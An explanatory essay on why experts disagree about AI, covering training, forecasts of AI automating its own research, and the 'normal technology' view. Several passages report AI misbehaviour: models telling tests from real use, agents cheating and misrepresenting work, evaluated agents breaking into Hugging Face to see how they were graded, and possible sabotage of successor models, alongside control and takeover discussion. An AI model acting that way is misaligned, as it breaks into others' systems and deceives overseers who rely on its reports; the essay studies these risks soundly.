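# Why experts disagree about AI: how the systems work, where they are heading, and what companies and governments owe

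## What the disagreement is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or answering a question about tax law. Nearly every system in the current dispute is built with deep learning, in which developers train a mathematical function on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. When ChatGPT launched in late 2022, systems of this kind could not reliably pass licensing exams in law or medicine. By early 2026 the leading ones could, and almost a billion people were using such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a summit in 2023.

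The people who build and study these systems agree about most of that history. They disagree, sometimes by decades, about what comes next, and about what companies and governments should do in the meantime. They disagree partly because nobody can fully explain how the systems do what they do. This is odd for machines that engineers have made, and it makes sense only once one knows how they make them.

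### How training works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A picture or a sentence goes in as a list of numbers, passes through layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons, and comes out as another list of numbers, which software turns into a label or a word. The parameters set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. In a network for recognising images, the first layers might respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces. The edge detectors develop during training, without a programmer designing them.

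Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break training into four ingredients. The architecture is the form of the function, f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) stands for all the parameters together. The data are examples, each of them an input paired with the output that the developer wants. The task is an error measure, L(θ), a single number for how badly the network does on the data with its present parameters. The learning rule changes the parameters so that this number falls:

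θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here t counts the steps. For each parameter, the gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the error would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the error. The learning rate, η (eta), sets the size of the move. The parameters start as random numbers.

A function with one parameter is enough to show the procedure. Let f(x; θ) = θx, and let the data be a single example in which the input 2 should give 6. The error is the squared difference between the function's output and 6, and θ starts at 1. The function returns 2, so the error is 16. The gradient is −16, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the rule raises θ by 1.6, to 2.6. The function then returns 5.2, and the error is 0.64. A second step takes θ to 2.92 and the error to about 0.03, and after a few more steps θ settles very close to 3.

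Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are trained with refined versions of this procedure, using hundreds of billions of parameters and trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of data. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," Simon and colleagues write. A researcher can record every parameter, gradient and error value during training, while most sciences cannot observe their objects so completely. The complexity of the process makes it hard to explain. The parameters all act on one another, small choices in the set-up change the course of training, and there is no simple way to describe the data. An engineer can therefore know the whole training procedure and read every number in the finished network, yet still be unable to explain how those numbers produce the network's behavior.

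Steam engines ran before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics, and the need to understand them helped produce one. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to emerge in a similar way and think they can already see pieces of it. But they also call present understanding primitive, because developers found most of their methods by trial and error and make little use of theory in their daily work.

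Generalisation, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data, is the hardest part to explain, and the toy example shows why. Its one data point (2 gives 6) fits both "multiply by three" and "square it and add two". For an input of 5, the first rule gives 15 and the second gives 27, and nothing in the training data shows which is right. A large network has so many parameters that a vast number of settings would fit its training data, many of them useless on new cases. Training still tends to find settings that work on new cases. The classical mathematics of learning, which was developed for much simpler models, can neither guarantee nor explain how well they work.

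### From text predictor to agent

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. The input is a stretch of writing, the right answer is the token that actually came next, and the error measure penalises the network for having given that token a low probability. Developers can train on so much text because the right answers are already in it and nobody has to label it by hand. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer. Its "attention" mechanism lets the network give some parts of the input, such as the noun that a later pronoun stands for, more weight than others.

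A network trained only to predict text continues whatever text it is given, so it often follows a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further in a second stage, called post-training, using examples of good answers, ratings by people, or problems in mathematics and programming whose solutions a computer can check. They also run a model with more computing power when someone uses it, so that it writes out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements in the year before their report came increasingly from these two sources, although more computing power in the first stage still helped.

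An agent is a language model that other software runs repeatedly to pursue a goal. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model requests a tool, the software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model makes its next request. This repeats until the model reports that the job is finished or somebody stops it. The same network may also answer questions in a chat window, where a person can read and reject a bad sentence, but mistakes are riskier in an agent because it may delete a file before anyone checks.

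Researchers measure progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. People arguing about AI's future constantly cite the time horizon, a measure built on such tasks. To calculate it, METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of software tasks and then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time or, more strictly, 80% of the time. An 80% horizon of three hours means that the model succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, not that the model runs for three hours.

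### Three questions

Experts disagree about three questions. The first is how AI systems work, specifically why training produces networks that generalise and what happens inside them. The second is how the systems will develop, how fast and how far. The third is what the companies that build them, and the governments that could regulate them, owe to everyone else while so much is unknown.

The answers to these questions are connected. Suppose that a company plans a model with ten times the computing power of its last one. It may be able to estimate quite accurately how well the new model will predict text by using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power. A health ministry is more concerned with whether the model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. That depends on which patterns the network learns from its data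 and how far it extends them to cases the data did not contain. A developer who cannot explain why the last model generalised as it did cannot work this out in advance for the next one, and has to build the model and test it.

In 2025, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models anyway, with additional safeguards. Whether they should have is a question about duty, and it arose because they did not know enough about their own products. Testing only partly fills that gap. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected. They describe governments as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating too early may entrench a measure that does not work, while waiting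 for proof may mean acting after the harm has occurred.

Forecasters can predict something without being able to explain it. Astronomers predicted eclipses long before anyone had a theory of gravity, and much AI forecasting similarly works by extending a trend. But a forecaster without a theory has no principled way to tell when the trend will change. Much of the disagreement about the coming years is about whether to trust these extrapolations.

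### What nearly everyone accepts

Experts agree on more than the public argument suggests. In July 2025, people from two opposed camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none. The workshop led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in Asterisk in November 2025. Its writers include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly. They also include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects will be gradual.

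Both camps agree that benchmark scores are rising rapidly, and both expected AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. METR's 80% time horizon for the best model rose from an hour and a half on 20 April 2026 to three hours and six minutes on 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to its chart.

Both camps also accept that a high benchmark score can overstate how useful a system is. Progress is often called "jagged" because systems that answer expert questions in science have also miscounted the objects in a picture or failed to recover from a simple slip in a long job. A system can do a task well on average and still sometimes fail at it, and none of the writers in Asterisk would have been very surprised if AI at the end of 2029 still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. The camps disagree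 about how large the gap is between benchmark performance and real work. Kapoor and Narayanan think it is large enough that people will still outperform the best AI in many jobs fifty years from now, while the *AI 2027* side treats some benchmarks as good evidence of how close automated AI research is.

Both also regard alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend) as unsolved. They would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and would not give current ones autonomous control of critical systems. Hardly anyone claims to have a complete theory of why the networks work. Even Simon and colleagues, who argue that a theory is coming, say no unified one exists yet.

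The list also includes misuse and failures that have already happened. Criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and both criminal groups and state-associated attackers use it in hacking, though nobody has systematic figures on how common most of this is. AI systems also invent facts and write faulty code. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The magazine Mother Jones cites the attack as a prominent case of models putting a good evaluation score ahead of what their designers wanted.

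### How far apart the forecasts are

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. By that they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. Definitions of AGI vary, but it usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The panel's version has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of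 human labour. That requires much more than automating AI research, so the definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. They don't explain most of it, because Lifland and colleagues also put a 35 to 65% chance on AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything before 2028, whereas the panel, again assuming AGI arrives before 2100, gave it a 25% chance by 2039.

The panel answered in April and May, months before the publication of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evidence that most influenced Lifland and colleagues. Outsiders cannot check much of that evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Forecasts have also shifted in both directions. During 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median dates for strong AGI later, by two and four years respectively, then moved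 them earlier in response to evidence from 2026. The overall trend is towards earlier dates. "Long timelines aren't what they used to be," said Helen Toner, who runs the research centre CSET, at a conference described in Pariser's *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (2026).

Most of the argument is between three views of the future. The first is that AI systems will soon take over the work of improving AI, and that progress will then accelerate sharply. The second is that AI is a normal technology that will transform the world gradually, much as electricity and the internet did, because adoption and real-world experience set the pace. The third is that today's methods lack something essential, so larger language models will not reach general intelligence by themselves, and researchers still have to find what is missing.

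Many experts hold some mixture of these views, which is easy to do because the views are partly conditional. *AI 2027* agrees that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that strong AGI within the decade would not be normal. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, belongs in neither camp. He had largely endorsed METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but became less comfortable with that position as new evidence came in. His doubts about 2027 do not depend on rejecting the finding, because an AI system that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields before it could surpass experts in those fields, and METR's report does not address how long that would take.

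## The view that AI will soon do its own research

The idea behind the shortest forecasts goes back at least to 1964, when I. J. Good, an early computer scientist quoted in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Good was speculating about machines that nobody could yet build, whereas people who hold the view today argue from systems already in use inside AI companies.

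People who hold this view argue that AI does a growing share of AI research, and that more and better AI labour speeds up the research, which in turn produces better AI. They accept that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but do not think this happens fast enough to cancel the speedup. They also argue that methods for keeping the systems safe improve more slowly than the systems do, so companies and governments have little time to act.

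The most prominent statement of this argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to manufacture.

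### What AI already does inside the companies

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. But writing code is only part of research and development (R&D). The company also reports that the share of R&D work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, which bears more directly on the argument.

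In 2023 the best AI systems could do AI research tasks that take an expert a few seconds, and today's best systems can do some that take hours or days. One automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues think AI may automate AI research before most other fields, because the work is mostly digital and success is often easy to measure. AI companies also know their own workflows and have a strong commercial reason to automate them.

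They write that "some tentative extrapolations" of recent trends suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. A rough calculation shows how a trend could lead to that date. A three-month project takes about 500 working hours, which is six doublings of an eight-hour task. If the length of task that AI can handle doubled every four months, six doublings would take two years. If it doubled every seven months, they would take three and a half years.

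Today's AI systems still have serious weaknesses as researchers. They sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. METR cautioned in November that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions at the essential stages of training, according to *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report from Știrile ProTV. Humans therefore still have to do some of the most important work, and the view that AI will soon do its own research depends on their share continuing to shrink.

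### From more labour to faster progress

Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, a single company's present computing power could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, provided the AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. To illustrate how much the number of researchers matters, they suggest that progress would probably slow dramatically if the companies had a tenth of their present researchers.

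This workforce would also grow through its own discoveries. When researchers find a way to run the same model with half the computing power, the company can run twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

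Diminishing returns work against this. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. Economists measure the returns to research effort with a number called r. When r is above 1, the research workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, and progress accelerates; when r is below 1, progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed at those levels after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

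Several obstacles could slow or prevent this, and the people predicting it do not claim to have ruled them out. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Nobody has settled whether experiments need proportionally more of it as frontier models grow, but if they do, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. Training runs can take three months or more, however many researchers there are. Some tasks may be hard to automate and delay the rest. Data could also run short, although AI agents can generate some by changing code and measuring what works, which is much harder to do in biology.

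The paper concludes that a "coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion exists and is consistent with the evidence, which is a weaker claim than a forecast. It also says that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close. The tenfold figure is best read as conditional, since it assumes away the obstacles that the paper describes as unresolved.

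### Why safety might fall behind

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez (2026) points out that a faster research cycle leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to notice when it goes wrong. Companies could use AI to monitor AI, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. In the worst case, a misaligned system sabotages the training of its successors.

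Defences outside the companies may be slow as well. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

This is the least quantified part of the argument, and its proponents accept an obvious counterargument, that AI could accelerate safety research too. Whether it does depends partly on how companies would use a lead over their rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, the small research group behind *AI 2027*, polled an audience of about a hundred people on this by show of hands. Roughly 40% of them worked at frontier AI companies. Respondents typically expected the first company to automate its research to be about three months ahead and to give up only a third of that lead, about a month, for the sake of safety, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége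 vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. A show of hands at a talk is weak evidence, but many of these respondents work at the companies that would decide how to use such a lead.

### The November forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach milestones in doing its own research. The main one is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which a company would choose over its best human researchers. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's median forecast was about 2030. By 10 November both had moved their medians to 2027.

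The report that most influenced Lifland and colleagues came from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. That is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power, which faster employees don't supply. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%.

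The surprise concerned an assumption that they had recently changed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had, largely because they had come to expect less speed-up before automation was complete.

They then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | What it assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
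| Research taste | AI keeps getting better at judging which research to pursue, at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report from using AI keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI's share of R&D tasks at Anthropic keeps rising on trend | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per unit of capability | Each gain on an index of benchmark scores adds more research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
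| Full model | Only those runs count that match the 1.7 figure for November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems. They share much of their data, some of it from a few months at a single company, so an error in METR's estimate would shift several of the dates together. The method that gives the latest date relies on staff reports of their own productivity, which Lifland and colleagues think may be too optimistic. The earliest date also moves later when they require the model to match a smaller speed-up, of 1.2, in May.

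### Where its holders differ

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, has given some of the starkest warnings. Speaking in a personal capacity, he saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government, Mother Jones reported. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. He considers the risk too large to accept, though he could still think that the next six months will probably pass without catastrophe.

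Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is similarly alarmed but more guarded about the evidence. She said some of it "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she has also called for far more and far better concrete evidence. Anthropic has defined its own threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and said in August that its models had not reached it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra took METR's report to mean that they apparently had.

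Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He and the head of OpenAI have urged a slowdown, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), and Anthropic has warned investors in its stock-market prospectus that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". Amodei wants companies to manage the pace of development, whereas the AI Futures Project would ideally have the whole industry pause and then negotiate an international agreement.

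The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was warning about superintelligence long before language models existed, goes further and wants nobody to build it with present methods. Its position does not depend on the 2027 forecast being right. If nobody knows how to make such a system safe, a later date such as 2040 would allow more time to prevent it but would not make building it any more justified.

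Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10 to 30%, Qubit reported. Many people who worry about such risks still expect the worst of them to be a few years away rather than a few months.

### Doubts from people who share the worry

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the November forecasts moved in the right direction but went too far. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if the companies did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. Because the timing is uncertain, he advises against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that would collapse if nothing decisive happened that year.

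He is also unimpressed that others changed their minds so sharply, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. But careful people who knew about those claims had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Before the November evidence, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6%.

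In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated research. The think tank IFP then examined the argument that AI will soon do its own research. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but a much poorer understanding of how much automation would accelerate AI's capabilities.

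The strongest evidence against the view would be steady or slowing progress while AI does more of the research. OpenAI published data in November that offer slight evidence of this. On a measure similar to METR's main one, the company found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, even though many employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* forecast or METR's trend implied.

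A defender could reply that ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress might have slowed without AI's help. Even if so, an explosion requires AI to do more than offset that difficulty. The pace at which progress steadies also matters. If Anthropic kept up its recent doubled rate, a SAR would still arrive by the end of 2027 under the simplest extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues, so the steady pace would be stronger evidence against an explosion than against that date. A return to the 2024 pace at a company where AI was doing most of the research would be evidence against both.

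## The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that most of the time between an invention and its effects is spent in hospitals, law firms and factories, working out how to use it. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher, by contrast, are about events inside a handful of companies. Narayanan and Kapoor made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of about 15,000 words that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025 and that they are now turning into a book.

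The word "normal" is often misunderstood. Narayanan and Kapoor also apply it to electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform mental work much as earlier machines transformed physical work. In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal". They disagree partly over the meaning of the word, which Narayanan uses to mean that the change will take decades and that people and institutions will direct it. He and Kapoor present this as the median outcome, without giving it a probability.

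### Where the years go

A technology passes through several stages before it changes an economy. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with a language model built in. People then start using the product, and eventually organisations change their structure, rules and jobs to suit it. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, calls these last two stages early adoption and adaptation. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, so a sudden improvement in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

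An example from hospitals shows why AI can take a long time to put into use. Epic, which sells software for patient records, built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs during training was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it had partly learned to recognise diagnoses that doctors had already made. Tests on old records could easily miss this mistake, because those records also contain the prescriptions.

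A better model did not solve the problem. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior*, a preprint that re-examines 12 published cases of clinical AI, includes a 2026 study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at several medical centres. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 on a standard measure of accuracy, where guessing would score 0.5. The measure is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. But only 13 to 26% of the model's alerts were correct.

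Both results are possible because most patients do not have sepsis. Suppose that 50 patients in 1,000 develop it, and that a model correctly flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 15% of the others. Only 40 of its roughly 180 alerts are right. Doctors who get that many false alarms may start acknowledging alerts just to dismiss them, and the preprint describes clinicians doing this and working around the recommendations. A hospital can therefore install the product and still get little from it. To get more, the hospital has to decide who answers an alert and who is accountable when a doctor overrides one, because no software company can make those decisions for it.

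Adaptation can take longer still. Factory owners who switched to electricity at first gained little efficiency. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. The benefits barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

Mistakes in medicine are unusually harmful, but Narayanan and Kapoor find similar delays elsewhere. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, took a few hours to master chess. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice, but their developers needed more than two decades because they could put the cars in harder conditions only when it was safe. AI developers also cannot simply collect what organisations know, because much of it is unwritten.

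Reliability is another obstacle. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) described his team's tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. This matters because an agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. The benchmarks the team examined gave both kinds of agent the same score.

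### What the adoption figures show

The essay's adoption figures date from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Newer figures show adoption rising but give much less evidence of an effect on final output.

In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, which used the same question throughout, the share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. At that rate, half of firms would be using it by early 2031, although adoption rarely grows at a constant rate. The question does not distinguish firms that use AI occasionally from those that have reorganised around it.

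*The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's survey of companies, found more change among large firms. Among those with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. These figures are self-reported, and profit is an imperfect measure of usefulness because competition can lead companies to pass savings on to customers.

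Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, so its effects should be easiest to see in software. Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Narayanan explains gaps like this by dividing software engineering into three parts: deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes integration, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. In his account, AI shortens the second part, which is perhaps a third of the work. If that is right, even instantaneous coding would let the same people produce at most 50% more, unless AI also sped up the rest.

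Jobs have held up better than some predictions implied. A decade ago Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their employment has grown, even though they use AI enthusiastically. Narayanan thinks one reason is that demand rises when a task becomes faster and cheaper. His other example, translation, is weaker. He said in July that translators' employment had stayed more or less stable, but the essay he wrote with Kapoor a year earlier listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

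All this is consistent with a gradual transition, but also with the early part of a much faster one, because people who expect AI to automate its own research in 2027 do not predict that most firms will profit from AI before then.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that people will stay in charge because better AI also makes the people who use it more capable. They reject the single scale of intelligence, often used in warnings about superintelligence, that ranks animals, people and machines and shows AI about to pass the human mark and keep going. They focus instead on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that people get most of it from knowledge and tools. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. Since AI is another tool, they argue, the relevant comparison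 is between AI working alone and people working with AI.

In chess, AI alone is already about as good as a person and AI working together, because the person can hardly improve on the program's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like this. Extreme speed seldom matters, and where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in control of the whole. They think many other fields are too unpredictable for AI to do much better than trained people.

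"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions could prove the paper wrong. An AI system could be superb at raising money for charity without refuting the prediction about persuasion, however, because people often donate willingly.

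Much depends on how many important tasks turn out to be like chess, in which people add little to what AI can do alone. Whether AI research is one of them matters most to the argument for an intelligence explosion.

### Control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. For people to lose control, a capable system would also have to acquire a great deal of power and then act against human interests. Many people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could stop such a system from acquiring power, so they focus on alignment, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on limiting its power.

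They would do this mostly with methods that engineers already use. A company can give an agent access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor it for unexpected behaviour and stop it automatically when a measurement passes a limit. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can oversee more capable ones. People need not approve every action, and Narayanan and Kapoor think requiring this would usually fail, because the person would approve actions without properly checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

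Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to extend trust to AI systems gradually. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before giving it anything important to do. But a deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. They regard deception as an important engineering problem, and expect AI both to make it possible and to help people detect it.

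Companies have to want to take these precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can fill the gaps. They point to self-driving cars, where Cruise deployed more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety results, lost its licence and fell behind. They acknowledge that social media went differently. Harm was hard to trace to a particular product, companies arguably neglected safety, and regulators were slow to act.

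### When the first customer is the AI company

Slow adoption of AI in hospitals need not slow down AI research, because AI companies are the first to use their own models. In his newsletter, *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) writes that AI may soon be able to develop its own successor. If so, people tracking adoption by other firms would get little warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their essay that AI developers already relied heavily on AI, so its role would more likely keep growing gradually than reach a single moment when self-improvement began. They also argued that research itself has limits, pointing to an analysis of more than a billion citations that found new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But their main point was that AI's benefits and risks come primarily from deployment, so their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily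 fast.

Narayanan gave a fuller answer in July 2026. He takes the companies' plans for recursive self-improvement seriously but thinks the term covers very different achievements. At one extreme, an AI system tries many small changes to its own design and keeps those that work, which he considers a glorified version of something researchers have automated for years. At the other, it replaces the ideas of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He expects AI to improve most on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as making models faster or cheaper to run, but nobody has a clear test for creativity. He suspects that today's models lack the human ability to find better ways of representing a problem while working on it, though he calls this a hypothesis.

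His team has begun to test AI on open-ended research. It gives agents a few thousand dollars and a question that other researchers have studied but not yet published on, so the agents cannot look up the answer and people who have spent months on the problem can judge the work. Kirgis and colleagues reported the first two cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how quickly AI is improving at such work.

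Narayanan also argues that self-improving AI would not automatically be humanlike, economically transformative or superintelligent. New medical treatments would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. This is a good argument against expecting an intelligence explosion to transform the whole economy within a year or two. It is less reassuring about danger, because a system that can attack computer networks could do harm without being widely adopted. He gave the talk before METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic.

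### What 2026 changed

This weakness became clear in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They said they had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, because they had underplayed how uneven its abilities are.

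These are substantial concessions. Their original argument relied on testing to catch an unsafe system before anyone trusted it with power, but in this case the testing itself gave the agents a chance to do harm. It also relied heavily on companies' self-interest, but OpenAI did not take adequate precautions.

Kapoor and Narayanan think much of their view has held up. The agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, so the public found out while the problem was still fairly small. They think this supports their expectation that AI's dangers will develop continuously, with visible warnings. They write that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, but that more capable agents will require better methods. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They now think agents may soon make widespread cyberattacks feasible,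 and they call for urgent action.

Narayanan says the framework holds unless some discontinuity, possibly from recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. A company's announcement that its model had built a successor would not be enough to change his mind, since he thinks that could happen without putting people out of work. "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, calls the adoption rate of new applications a key figure to watch and reports no known cases of rapid adoption in highly consequential work, even where regulation was absent. It would count heavily against this view if hospitals or courts quickly handed important decisions to AI, or if an AI system clearly beat teams of trained forecasters at predicting elections.

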